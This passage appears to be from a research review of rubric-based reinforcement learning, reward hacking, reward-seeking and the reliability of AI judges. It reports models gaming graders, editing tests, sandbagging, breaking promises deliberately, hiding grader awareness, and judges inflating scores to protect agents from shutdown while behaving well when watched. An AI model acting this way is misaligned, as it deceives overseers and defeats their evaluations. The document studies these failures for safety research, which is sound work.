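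Updating the rubric during training might help it keep up with changes in the policy. DR Tulu (2025), a project on long research reports, uses rubrics that evolve as training proceeds, and online rubric elicitation (2025) draws new criteria from comparing pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues say such methods can help reduce reward hacking, but they tested neither in CHERRL, where the effect would have been easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues' work on excellent answers gives the general idea some support. Their refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality, and they checked this partly on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics.

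### Repairs with an outside check

The most useful evidence that a repair works comes from an evaluator unlike the training grader. Three repairs have at least one result from such an evaluator. In the table, higher scores are better, and scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Repair | Training grader | Evaluator | Without the repair | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
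| Rubric Dropout, science | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| ProRubric, medicine | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Distillation instead of fine-tuning, medicine | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| Distillation instead of fine-tuning, science | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.5 | 82.9 |

None of these results comes from people judging the trained models' answers.

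The last row is hard to reconcile with the regrading. GPT-4o-mini had similar instructions to ignore empty claims, yet it scored the two science models almost equally, whereas Qwen3-32B had scored one less than half as high as the other. The table may use an earlier version of the fine-tuned model, from before empty claims dominated its output, or GPT-4o-mini may have missed them. The medical result is clearer, but the advantage may have little to do with hacking, since the researchers also found that long fine-tuning left some models less able to improve afterwards.

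### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues' method, leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a new random selection of them at each step. It ignores the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the answers' scores remain comparable. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

The idea is that a shortcut often satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organised", that appears in many rubrics. If that criterion counts only some of the time, the shortcut becomes an unreliable source of reward. Suppose that each criterion has a chance *f* of dropping out. An answer's lead over its group then shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − *f*, which GRPO's normalisation cancels. What remains is noise:

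variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²

When *f* is one half, an answer with a 6-point lead from a single criterion has a lead of either 6 or 0 after dropout, with a standard deviation of 3. If the lead comes from six criteria worth a point each, the standard deviation is only about 1.2. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisiest for answers that depend on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

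The scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600 for an 8-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria dropped. Dropout also reduced false credit in science, from 37.3% of criteria to 29.5%. The gains were largest on criteria that require substance, such as HealthBench's criteria about responding to the user's situation, where the pass rate rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to slightly below that of ordinary training.

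Claude comes from a different developer than GPT-4o-mini, and both benchmarks were new to the policy. But Claude also graded against a rubric, so its scores couldn't reflect faults that the benchmarks' rubrics leave out. Each condition was run only once.

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score Claude gave the ordinary policy peaked at 67.5 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. With half the criteria dropped, the score peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better model than using dropout and continuing to train. Finding that peak requires only occasional checks with a stronger grader. By Yang and colleagues' figures, Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every answer but affordable for a check every 20 steps.

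A refinement called Block Dropout handles criteria that nearly duplicate each other. If three criteria contain the same requirement and each has a one-half chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Block Dropout drops them as a group half the time. It further improved Claude's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, an existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. They guess that it put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

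### Making criteria stand or fall together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric to counter policies that miss the crucial decision but recover the lost points on other criteria. Before training, a model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. For a medical emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds the credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

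This makes the value of an easy criterion depend on the other criteria in its group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets each of the other two half the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's weight only a quarter of the time. If the policy nearly always meets the other two, meeting the third earns the weight almost every time. A policy therefore gains more by completing one group than by meeting only the easy criteria in several.

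In one of the paper's examples, a user writes only "My baby has a fever". The policy trained on a weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. The ProRubric policy used 5,300 characters and met both.

The gain in the table is an average over three runs. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved even more, from 29.5 to 45.8. GPT-5.6-luna, a second outside judge, ranked the methods in nearly the same order. Results on MedQA, a medical exam that needs no AI judge, give more modest support. The untrained model scored 65.2%, the weighted-sum policy 62.6% and the ProRubric policy 65.1%, so ProRubric avoided the drop but did not add knowledge.

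The ProRubric policy covered more of each case's own rubric than the untrained model did, scoring 35.0 against 26.6, but it scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, where the untrained model scored 54.1. When the two judges graded without a rubric, they disagreed about whether the ProRubric policy was better than the untrained model. Credit under ProRubric still adds up across groups, so extra material raises the score, and the ProRubric answers averaged 9,800 characters against the untrained model's 3,000.

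In medicine, the new groups may not be necessary, because asking the grader for one overall score on the original rubric did equally well, at 36.7. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of the loss, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

In one of the paper's comparisons, fine-tuning the same model on example answers that came with the training data, without a grader or reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than both the repaired policy and the untrained model. Performance fell elsewhere, with the larger model's GPQA-Diamond score dropping from 42.9 to 31.0. Still, a developer who has good example answers should probably try fine-tuning on them before trying to repair a reward.

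### Penalties that move the problem

The KL penalty is the oldest defence. On medical prompts, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the penalty restored quality only by preventing learning. With a coefficient of 0.04, the policy ended up close to the untrained model in both scores and length.

A penalty can also replace one shortcut with another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages and are rewarded for sentences that the passages support. Copied sentences are almost always supported, so copying raises the reward. For every model and question set tested, answers with more copied text received higher rewards than other answers to the same question.

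The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with two defences. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more often. A direct penalty on copying reduced it, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and the share of vacuous text rose to 67.4%. A nearly empty answer contains few unsupported claims and little copied text, so it satisfies both the reward and the penalty. Training on preference pairs also led to copying, even when the two answers in each pair contained nearly equal amounts of copied text.

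The study attributes the problem to GRPO giving each answer a single advantage. Its proposed remedy credits each sentence separately and compares it with the sentences in all the other answers to the question.

### Giving the grader the answer

For factual questions, the simplest repair is to show the grader a reference answer. Yue and Vance tested this on trivia questions, counting the wrong answers that small models picked up in training. The models picked up 0.28 wrong answers per training question from graders without a reference, 0.05 from a grader with one, and 0.01 when their answers were matched against an answer key instead. Wrong answers were identified using the answer key, so this result doesn't depend on another model's opinion.

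The mistakes that remained mostly did not carry over to new questions. For two of the small models, graders gave 0.25 extra reward on the training questions to wrong answers typical of the grader's own model, but between 0 and 0.03 on new questions. For a third model, whose grader accepted free-form replies, the effect was 0.29 on training questions and 0.17 on new ones, and it was the form of the reply that carried over.

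## Models that learn what the grader rewards

Most of the policies described so far could exploit their graders without representing that a grader existed. A medical model may pad its answers only because training reinforced padding. A more capable model could instead infer what its grader probably rewards and produce that. This would be harder to notice because the model would behave well wherever the grader is right.

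One policy might try to do what its developers want, while another tries to do what its grader rewards. When the grader's verdicts match the developers' wishes, both policies write the same answers and earn the same reward, so training favors neither. When the grader departs from those wishes, say on 8% of prompts, the grader-pleasing policy earns more. A better grader would shrink that 8%, but even a perfect one would only make the two policies' rewards equal. The grader-pleasing policy earns less only when it misjudges what the grader rewards, which presumably happens less often as models improve.

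*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls this second disposition reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches a deployed model. A reward-seeker may value approval for its own sake or use it to protect another goal, for instance by giving developers no reason to modify it. A model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats, so the researchers measure reward-seeking on one kind of task at a time.

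Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking, and neither implies the other. A model can hack its reward out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult software tests, without considering how its work is scored. A reward-seeking model may never hack if its grader rewards good work. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes a clear example of reward-seeking. A training checkpoint of o3, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 when a stray block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

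### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If the prompt states the grader's preference, a capable model may recognise the test. When the grader's preferred code style differed from the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user's way. Another model sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, so it passed the test by seeking reward. Reading the chain of thought doesn't solve the problem either. On a set of prompts about graders, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted in its favour in 39% to 42%.

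Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs in models by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though some claim were true. The claims were about three choices of Python style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer loop. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer but never how AI models behave, so that a model couldn't simply imitate behavior it had read about.

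Planting one belief at a time didn't work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. A helpful model might likewise assume that users want whatever graders want. The researchers therefore gave the grader an opponent. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure compares how often the two copies write comprehensions:

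grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer them

The gap is positive if a model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users. If the rates were 80% and 50%, the gap would be 30 points. A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so for averages across tests the researchers converted each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), before subtracting. In those units, the same gap is about 1.4. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership as the opponent, and with an invented EU law as a control that they expected to have little effect.

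To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, each to please one party. On short Python tasks, every gap showed the version favouring the party it was trained to please. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's tendency to favour the grader. A positive gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is a reward-seeker. A change in the gap between two checkpoints is better evidence, because both checkpoints learned from the same documents.

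### What happened during o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that built up o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of style, pair of parties and direction, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests. Ten of the tests set the coding task inside an ethical conflict, such as pressure to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted.

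On average over the 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. In the researchers' statistical model, the probability of an increase was above 95% for 27 of the 42 combinations of test and opponent, but only 60% to 81% on Agentic Coding, which consists of ordinary programming exercises done with tools. These probabilities allow for chance variation in the answers but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, and the team did each run only once. When they repeated one run five times on a smaller model, using largely overlapping documents, the results stayed within six points of each other.

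The later checkpoints also recalled the planted facts more often in their chains of thought, which could widen the gap without any change in the model's preferences. The gap still widened when the researchers counted only the answers that recalled the facts correctly. This check is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of the ten ethical tests. Another possibility is that a model associates code style more with graders than with users or executives as it gets better at programming. Using Python's official style guide as the opponent would test this, but the team hasn't yet done so.

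The researchers then tested honesty instead of code style. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model needed an editing tool to finish its work, but could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards task completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
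|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." The effect was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one in a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

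The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had learned anything from the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded task completion (87%), so that belief changed little. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the rate was only 9%, even though the company's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A developer with a good grader could get honest behaviour from such a model, but the honesty might not last if the model stopped believing that someone was grading it.

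### Models that had learned to cheat

If the method works, models that cheat for reward should show larger gaps. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On the comprehension measure, GPT-OSS-120B's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 after this training, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the GPT-OSS model became reward-seeking faster. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

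Reward-seeking can also grow when there is little visible cheating. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), which covers part of the same o3 run, found that successful reward hacking was very rare throughout. A developer who counted only successful hacks would have had little warning that the model was becoming more sensitive to its grader.

Højmark and colleagues are cautious about how widely their method applies. They needed many attempts to make the planted beliefs affect behaviour, so a small gap in a new model could mean only that the documents were badly designed. Future models may detect planted beliefs and hide their reaction. The evidence about training comes from one run, mostly on short, simple tasks. The test also compares only the parties the researchers chose, and something they left out, such as OpenAI's written behaviour specification,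 might influence the model more than the grader does.

### From coding rewards to rubrics and specifications

The o3 run rewarded capabilities, and Redwood's models trained on unit tests, so neither result is direct evidence about rubric or specification graders. The difference could matter because coding tasks often contain clear cues about scoring, such as visible tests, which is partly why the researchers chose them. A question about chest pain has no such cue, and its rubric differs from the next question's, so a model has less to gain from learning to predict what its grader rewards.

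A language model grader, unlike a unit test, can reward the same features in answers to many different prompts. A policy that learns that its grader accepts loosely relevant statements, or favors safety disclaimers, can use that knowledge on almost any prompt. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy wrote text designed to earn high scores, and the fine-tuned student in *OPD Before RL* told its grader that the answer met the rubric. These could be habits that training reinforced, with no underlying belief about the grader. The belief-contrast method could help distinguish such habits from behavior that depends on a belief. Researchers could teach one copy of a medical model that graders prefer short answers and patients prefer long ones, teach another copy the opposite, and compare the lengths of their answers.

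Specifications raise a more awkward problem, because deliberative alignment teaches the model the same text that its grader uses. If the grader scores only answers, its scores can't distinguish a model that uses the specification as a guide to good behaviour from one that uses it to earn reward, as long as both follow the text.

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one symptom of grading only answers. They counted how often a model's reasoning and its final answer to a harmful prompt disagreed about safety, as when the model planned to comply and then refused. On StrongREJECT, this happened in 26.2% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-20B had no such mismatches on StrongREJECT but had them in 5.8% of responses on another set of prompts. The researchers attribute these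 mismatches to rewards that cover only the answer. That explanation fits the DeepSeek model poorly, because DeepSeek trained it to copy a larger model's outputs and gave it no reinforcement learning of its own. A model can also produce such a mismatch without any belief about a grader.

### Training against covert actions

The closest evidence on specification graders comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an earlier collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers used deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote a short specification of principles against deception, trained o3 and o4-mini on it, and tested both models in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions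 fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

A grader with a written specification therefore helped produce a very large change in measured behaviour. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI reports that the released version of o3 sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment". The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. The 0.4% rate therefore applies to situations in which the model often suspects a test, and the rate could be higher where it does not.

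Højmark and colleagues also report that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They call this preliminary support for a wider worry about reward-seeking models. If such a model lies in a training scenario and loses reward for it, it could become more honest in general, or it could learn only that graders penalise lying in scenarios like that one. In the second case, the training would not make the model more honest in situations that look different, even if every verdict the grader gave was correct.

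OpenAI traced where this awareness came from. Its researchers use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario itself. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming in general rose on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

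Comparing o3 at the end of capabilities training with the released version shows how later training, including safety training, affected this habit. In the sandbagging test, a model has an incentive to do badly on purpose.

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
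| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, where the model might falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% after safety training. The apparent success on the log test has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell which is right.

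### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers now look for this kind of reasoning in their own training runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that snapshots from early in training generated guesses about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

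Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that got unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The card also has a section on grader awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

The strongest of these findings is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, Fable 5 internally distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't. This distinction grew over training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model against its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward. Steering provides the same kind of causal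 evidence as the belief-contrast method, but does so by intervening inside the model.

Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the same card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading and 6% showed active exploitation. The awareness changed how the model presented its work, through hedging and remarks such as "as you asked", but did not change the code. A rubric grader reads this presentation, which unit tests do not check, so the same habit could earn more reward under a rubric.

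OpenAI and Anthropic continue this reporting in their newest cards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on metagaming in training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's November card and includes a section on grader awareness that the model expresses. Models' written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to this awareness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, a low rate of written comments about graders would be weaker evidence of low grader awareness in Astra than it was in o3.

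### Whether the habit stays in settings like training

A more reassuring interpretation of these findings is that models may think about graders mainly when a task resembles their training. Several results fit this. In recent samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. Digital Applied reports that Fable 5's rate of grader awareness falls from 24% in the risky training environments to about 3% in deployment.

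The reasoning also depended on what was at stake in the scenario. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, the model's awareness of being tested rose over training when a high score would block its deployment. It didn't rise in a version where a low score would block deployment, which gave the model no reason to do badly. On capability tests, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test. OpenAI's researchers also looked for a broader turn towards bad behaviour, such as a villainous persona, at the end of o3's capabilities training and found none. They say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

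OpenAI's deployment figures are only partly reassuring, because they count only reasoning that the model wrote down and a monitor flagged, while Anthropic's monitors detected awareness that the models never expressed. Deployment can also resemble training. A coding agent's daily work is much like the tasks it trained on, including the unit tests. The overlap may be even greater for a model trained with rubrics, because developers take many of their training prompts from ordinary conversations. A habit confined to settings that resemble training could then appear in much of the model's normal use.

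## Whether this evidence covers a misaligned judge

Models that learn to think about their graders are the same kind of model that developers use as graders, so a judge could have aims of its own too. A judge is misaligned if those aims conflict with its developers' and it would give a wrong verdict to advance them. Successful training runs might seem to show that AI judges are trustworthy anyway. Set out in steps, the argument is:

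1. Models trained against AI graders improved on checks that didn't depend on those graders.
2. They could not have improved unless the rewards mostly tracked what the developers wanted.
3. So the graders mostly tracked it on those tasks.
4. So developers can trust such graders to oversee other models.

A few results support the opening premise well. Experts preferred the research plans written by Goel and colleagues' trained model, and outside reviewers rated OpenAI's safe completions slightly safer than the answers they replaced. Accurate rewards may not be the only explanation for these gains, which could also reflect the rubric, the training data or an easy grading task. Still, it's reasonable to conclude the graders were mostly right on those tasks.

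Trusting AI judges as overseers is a much bigger step than using them as graders in training. A grader scores many thousands of answers, and its average performance is what matters. An overseer decides whether a particular answer or action is acceptable, and a single wrong decision may do serious harm.

A misaligned judge would have had little reason to misgrade an ordinary question about chest pain, so it could have produced the same good results as an honest one. Suppose a developer thinks a judge has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If honest and misaligned judges would each have trained a good model 90% of the time, seeing a good model leaves the estimate at 5%. Even if a misaligned judge would have trained one just 45% of the time, the estimate falls only to 2.6%.

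### Rare and serious cases

A grader's rare errors make almost no difference to training. A grader that errs on 0.1% of cases in each direction leaves 99.8% of the learning signal intact, according to the formula in Gupta and Joshi's survey. The policy might learn to exploit such an error, but Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploit the patterns they already write often. Training is therefore unlikely to expose an error in a situation that rarely comes up.

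Developers can also audit a judge by checking a random sample of its verdicts. If its true rate of bad verdicts is *p*, the chance of finding none in 3,000 audits is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A clean audit therefore puts the rate of bad verdicts below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That still allows about 1,000 bad verdicts in a million. A training run with 256 answers per step and 20 criteria per answer produces a million verdicts in about 195 steps. To bring the limit down to one in a million, people would have to check about three million verdicts and find nothing wrong.

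The limit also applies only to the mix of cases that the audit sampled. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 cases and the judge gets it wrong every time. A random audit of 3,000 verdicts has a 74% chance of missing that situation, in which case it provides no evidence about how the judge handles it. Developers can get a useful limit by drawing all 3,000 audited verdicts from that situation, but only if they think of it in advance.

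The 0.1% limit holds only if the auditors recognise every bad verdict they review. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%, and if they recognise none, the audit sets no limit.

### Tasks that people can't check

Most of the successful graders had help from people or stronger models, often a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that could see the source document behind an answer with judges that couldn't. Without the document, judges at three levels of capability had a balanced accuracy of 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. With it, the worst judge scored 0.775. A stronger model couldn't make up for the missing document, and no reference answer exists for problems that nobody has solved.

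Agreement between judges can also mislead on hard questions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) looked at cases from the European Court of Human Rights. AI judges agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators, and they were too generous about the hardest step, proportionality, which means deciding whether a restriction on a right went too far. The annotators could show that the judges were wrong, but on a task beyond human experts, developers would see only the agreement.

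People who can't check a verdict can at least look at how the judge reached it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposes a measure called rationale consistency. The researchers split human experts' explanations for preferring one answer into separate points. Each judge then listed five reasons for its own choice, and another model matched the reasons to the points, using each reason at most once:

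rationale consistency = average of (human points matched ÷ all human points)

In one example, a user asked for ads for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human expert. o3 checked the lengths, noted that the other answer never named the product, and matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini credited the winning answer for its emoji and its heading, which described it as "Under 100 Characters", and matched none of the expert's points. A judge that accepts such a heading as proof is easy to fool, and the fine-tuned student in *OPD Before RL* learned to write this kind of claim.

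The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. A second human expert might also miss many of the first expert's points, so 0.4 could be closer to human performance than it seems.

The more worrying result came when the team trained a judge. The table shows that judge's rationale consistency on two sets of cases and the share of its reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it with the other.

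| Judge | General cases | Creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Its verdicts still earned almost the same reward during training as those of the judge that also had to give good reasons, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

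The paper calls this deceptive alignment, a term that usually means a model behaves well to hide other aims. Nothing suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything when it praised an emoji. Good reasons also wouldn't show that a judge is aligned, because a misaligned judge could presumably score well on its reasons by listing the ones an expert would expect. When the researchers rewarded the judge only for its reasons, its verdicts stopped matching its reasoning.

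### Honest and motivated errors

A judge's error can be honest, because the judge missed something or didn't know it, or motivated by what the verdict would bring about. The two kinds of error can look identical in a single case, and most of the evidence of bias in judges fits either.

Self-preference is the best-studied example. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often a judge wrongly passed them:

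self-preference ratio = wrong passes on the judge's own answers ÷ wrong passes on unrelated models' answers

Both figures are rates, so a judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. On IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, programs determined whether each criterion was met. On HealthBench, a majority vote of five models determined this.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
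|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's figure of 20 overstates the bias. Its LiveCodeBench verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the ratio probably uses a very small number of mistakes on other models' code as its baseline. Its IFEval figure has a very wide margin of error. But the bias can matter in practice. On HealthBench, GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and the small Gemma-4B inflated its own by nearly 11.

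One innocent explanation for self-preference is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. That can't fully explain it, because GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 on the code that judges found hardest to assess. Another is that a model that misreads a problem will write the wrong program and then approve it because of the same misreading, which would produce self-preference even if the model had no goal of favouring itself.

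*The Judge Is Not Impartial* also gives some reason to doubt that loyalty contributes to self-preference. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced their self-preference by about 8%, whereas a judge deliberately favouring its own side should have become more biased. However, the judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. A developer that uses one of its models to oversee another should therefore expect some leniency, whether or not loyalty is the cause.

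Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related effect when they kept the text the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. Ten models judged code and computer actions either in a fresh conversation or straight after producing them, and were more lenient in the second case. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. GPT-5 separated its own working patches from its broken ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation (AUROC 0.99), but less well when it wrote and rated the code in the same response (0.89). The effect was much weaker or absent for work by other models or people, so testing on a fixed set of examples can make a model that monitors its own work look more reliable than it is.

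Khullar and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to have the same cause as deliberate collusion between models. A rubric grader usually sees each answer in a fresh conversation, which should avoid most of the bias. For that reason, the success of rubric training doesn't show how well an agent will review its own work.

Researchers can look for motivated error more directly by telling a judge what its verdict will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Three of the four conditions added a sentence saying that low scores would get the model that wrote the answers retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users. The table shows the share of subtly harmful answers that each judge called unsafe on one benchmark.

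| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

All three judges became more lenient whichever consequence they read about. If they had wanted to protect the other model, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, but for DeepSeek-R1 it had the smallest. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training has taught the judges to avoid conflict. Any extra sentence might also have had some effect, since none of the four conditions added an irrelevant one. Some of the leniency made verdicts more accurate, because the judges also flagged fewer safe answers.

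The result is still a problem for catching this by reading a judge's reasoning. A keyword search of 4,560 judgments by DeepSeek-R1 found no mention of the consequences. The model may have considered them without writing anything down, or the sentence may have affected its verdicts without any reasoning.

The clearest evidence of motivated verdicts comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song that tested eight leading models. In one scenario, the model scored 20 outputs by another AI agent, knowing that a low total would get that agent shut down. The researchers had written the outputs to fail. In another, the model had to grade a company's results from A to C. The company's losses were heavy enough to warrant a C, which would trigger the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent, but it could read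 about their past work together.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that models inflated the scores of weak agents to keep them above the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro's errors were plainly motivated, since it invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct and reasoned that this would save the other agent. In some cases, a model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it, and changed the scores when it thought they weren't. An audit that the judge could recognise would miss this behaviour, however large the sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly to do the task, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

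*Peer preservation in LLMs* later repeated parts of the study with five of the models. Most effects went in the same direction, but their sizes often differed, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. Models protected the employee about as much as the AI agent, so they don't seem to have a special loyalty to other AIs. Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Possible causes include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm.

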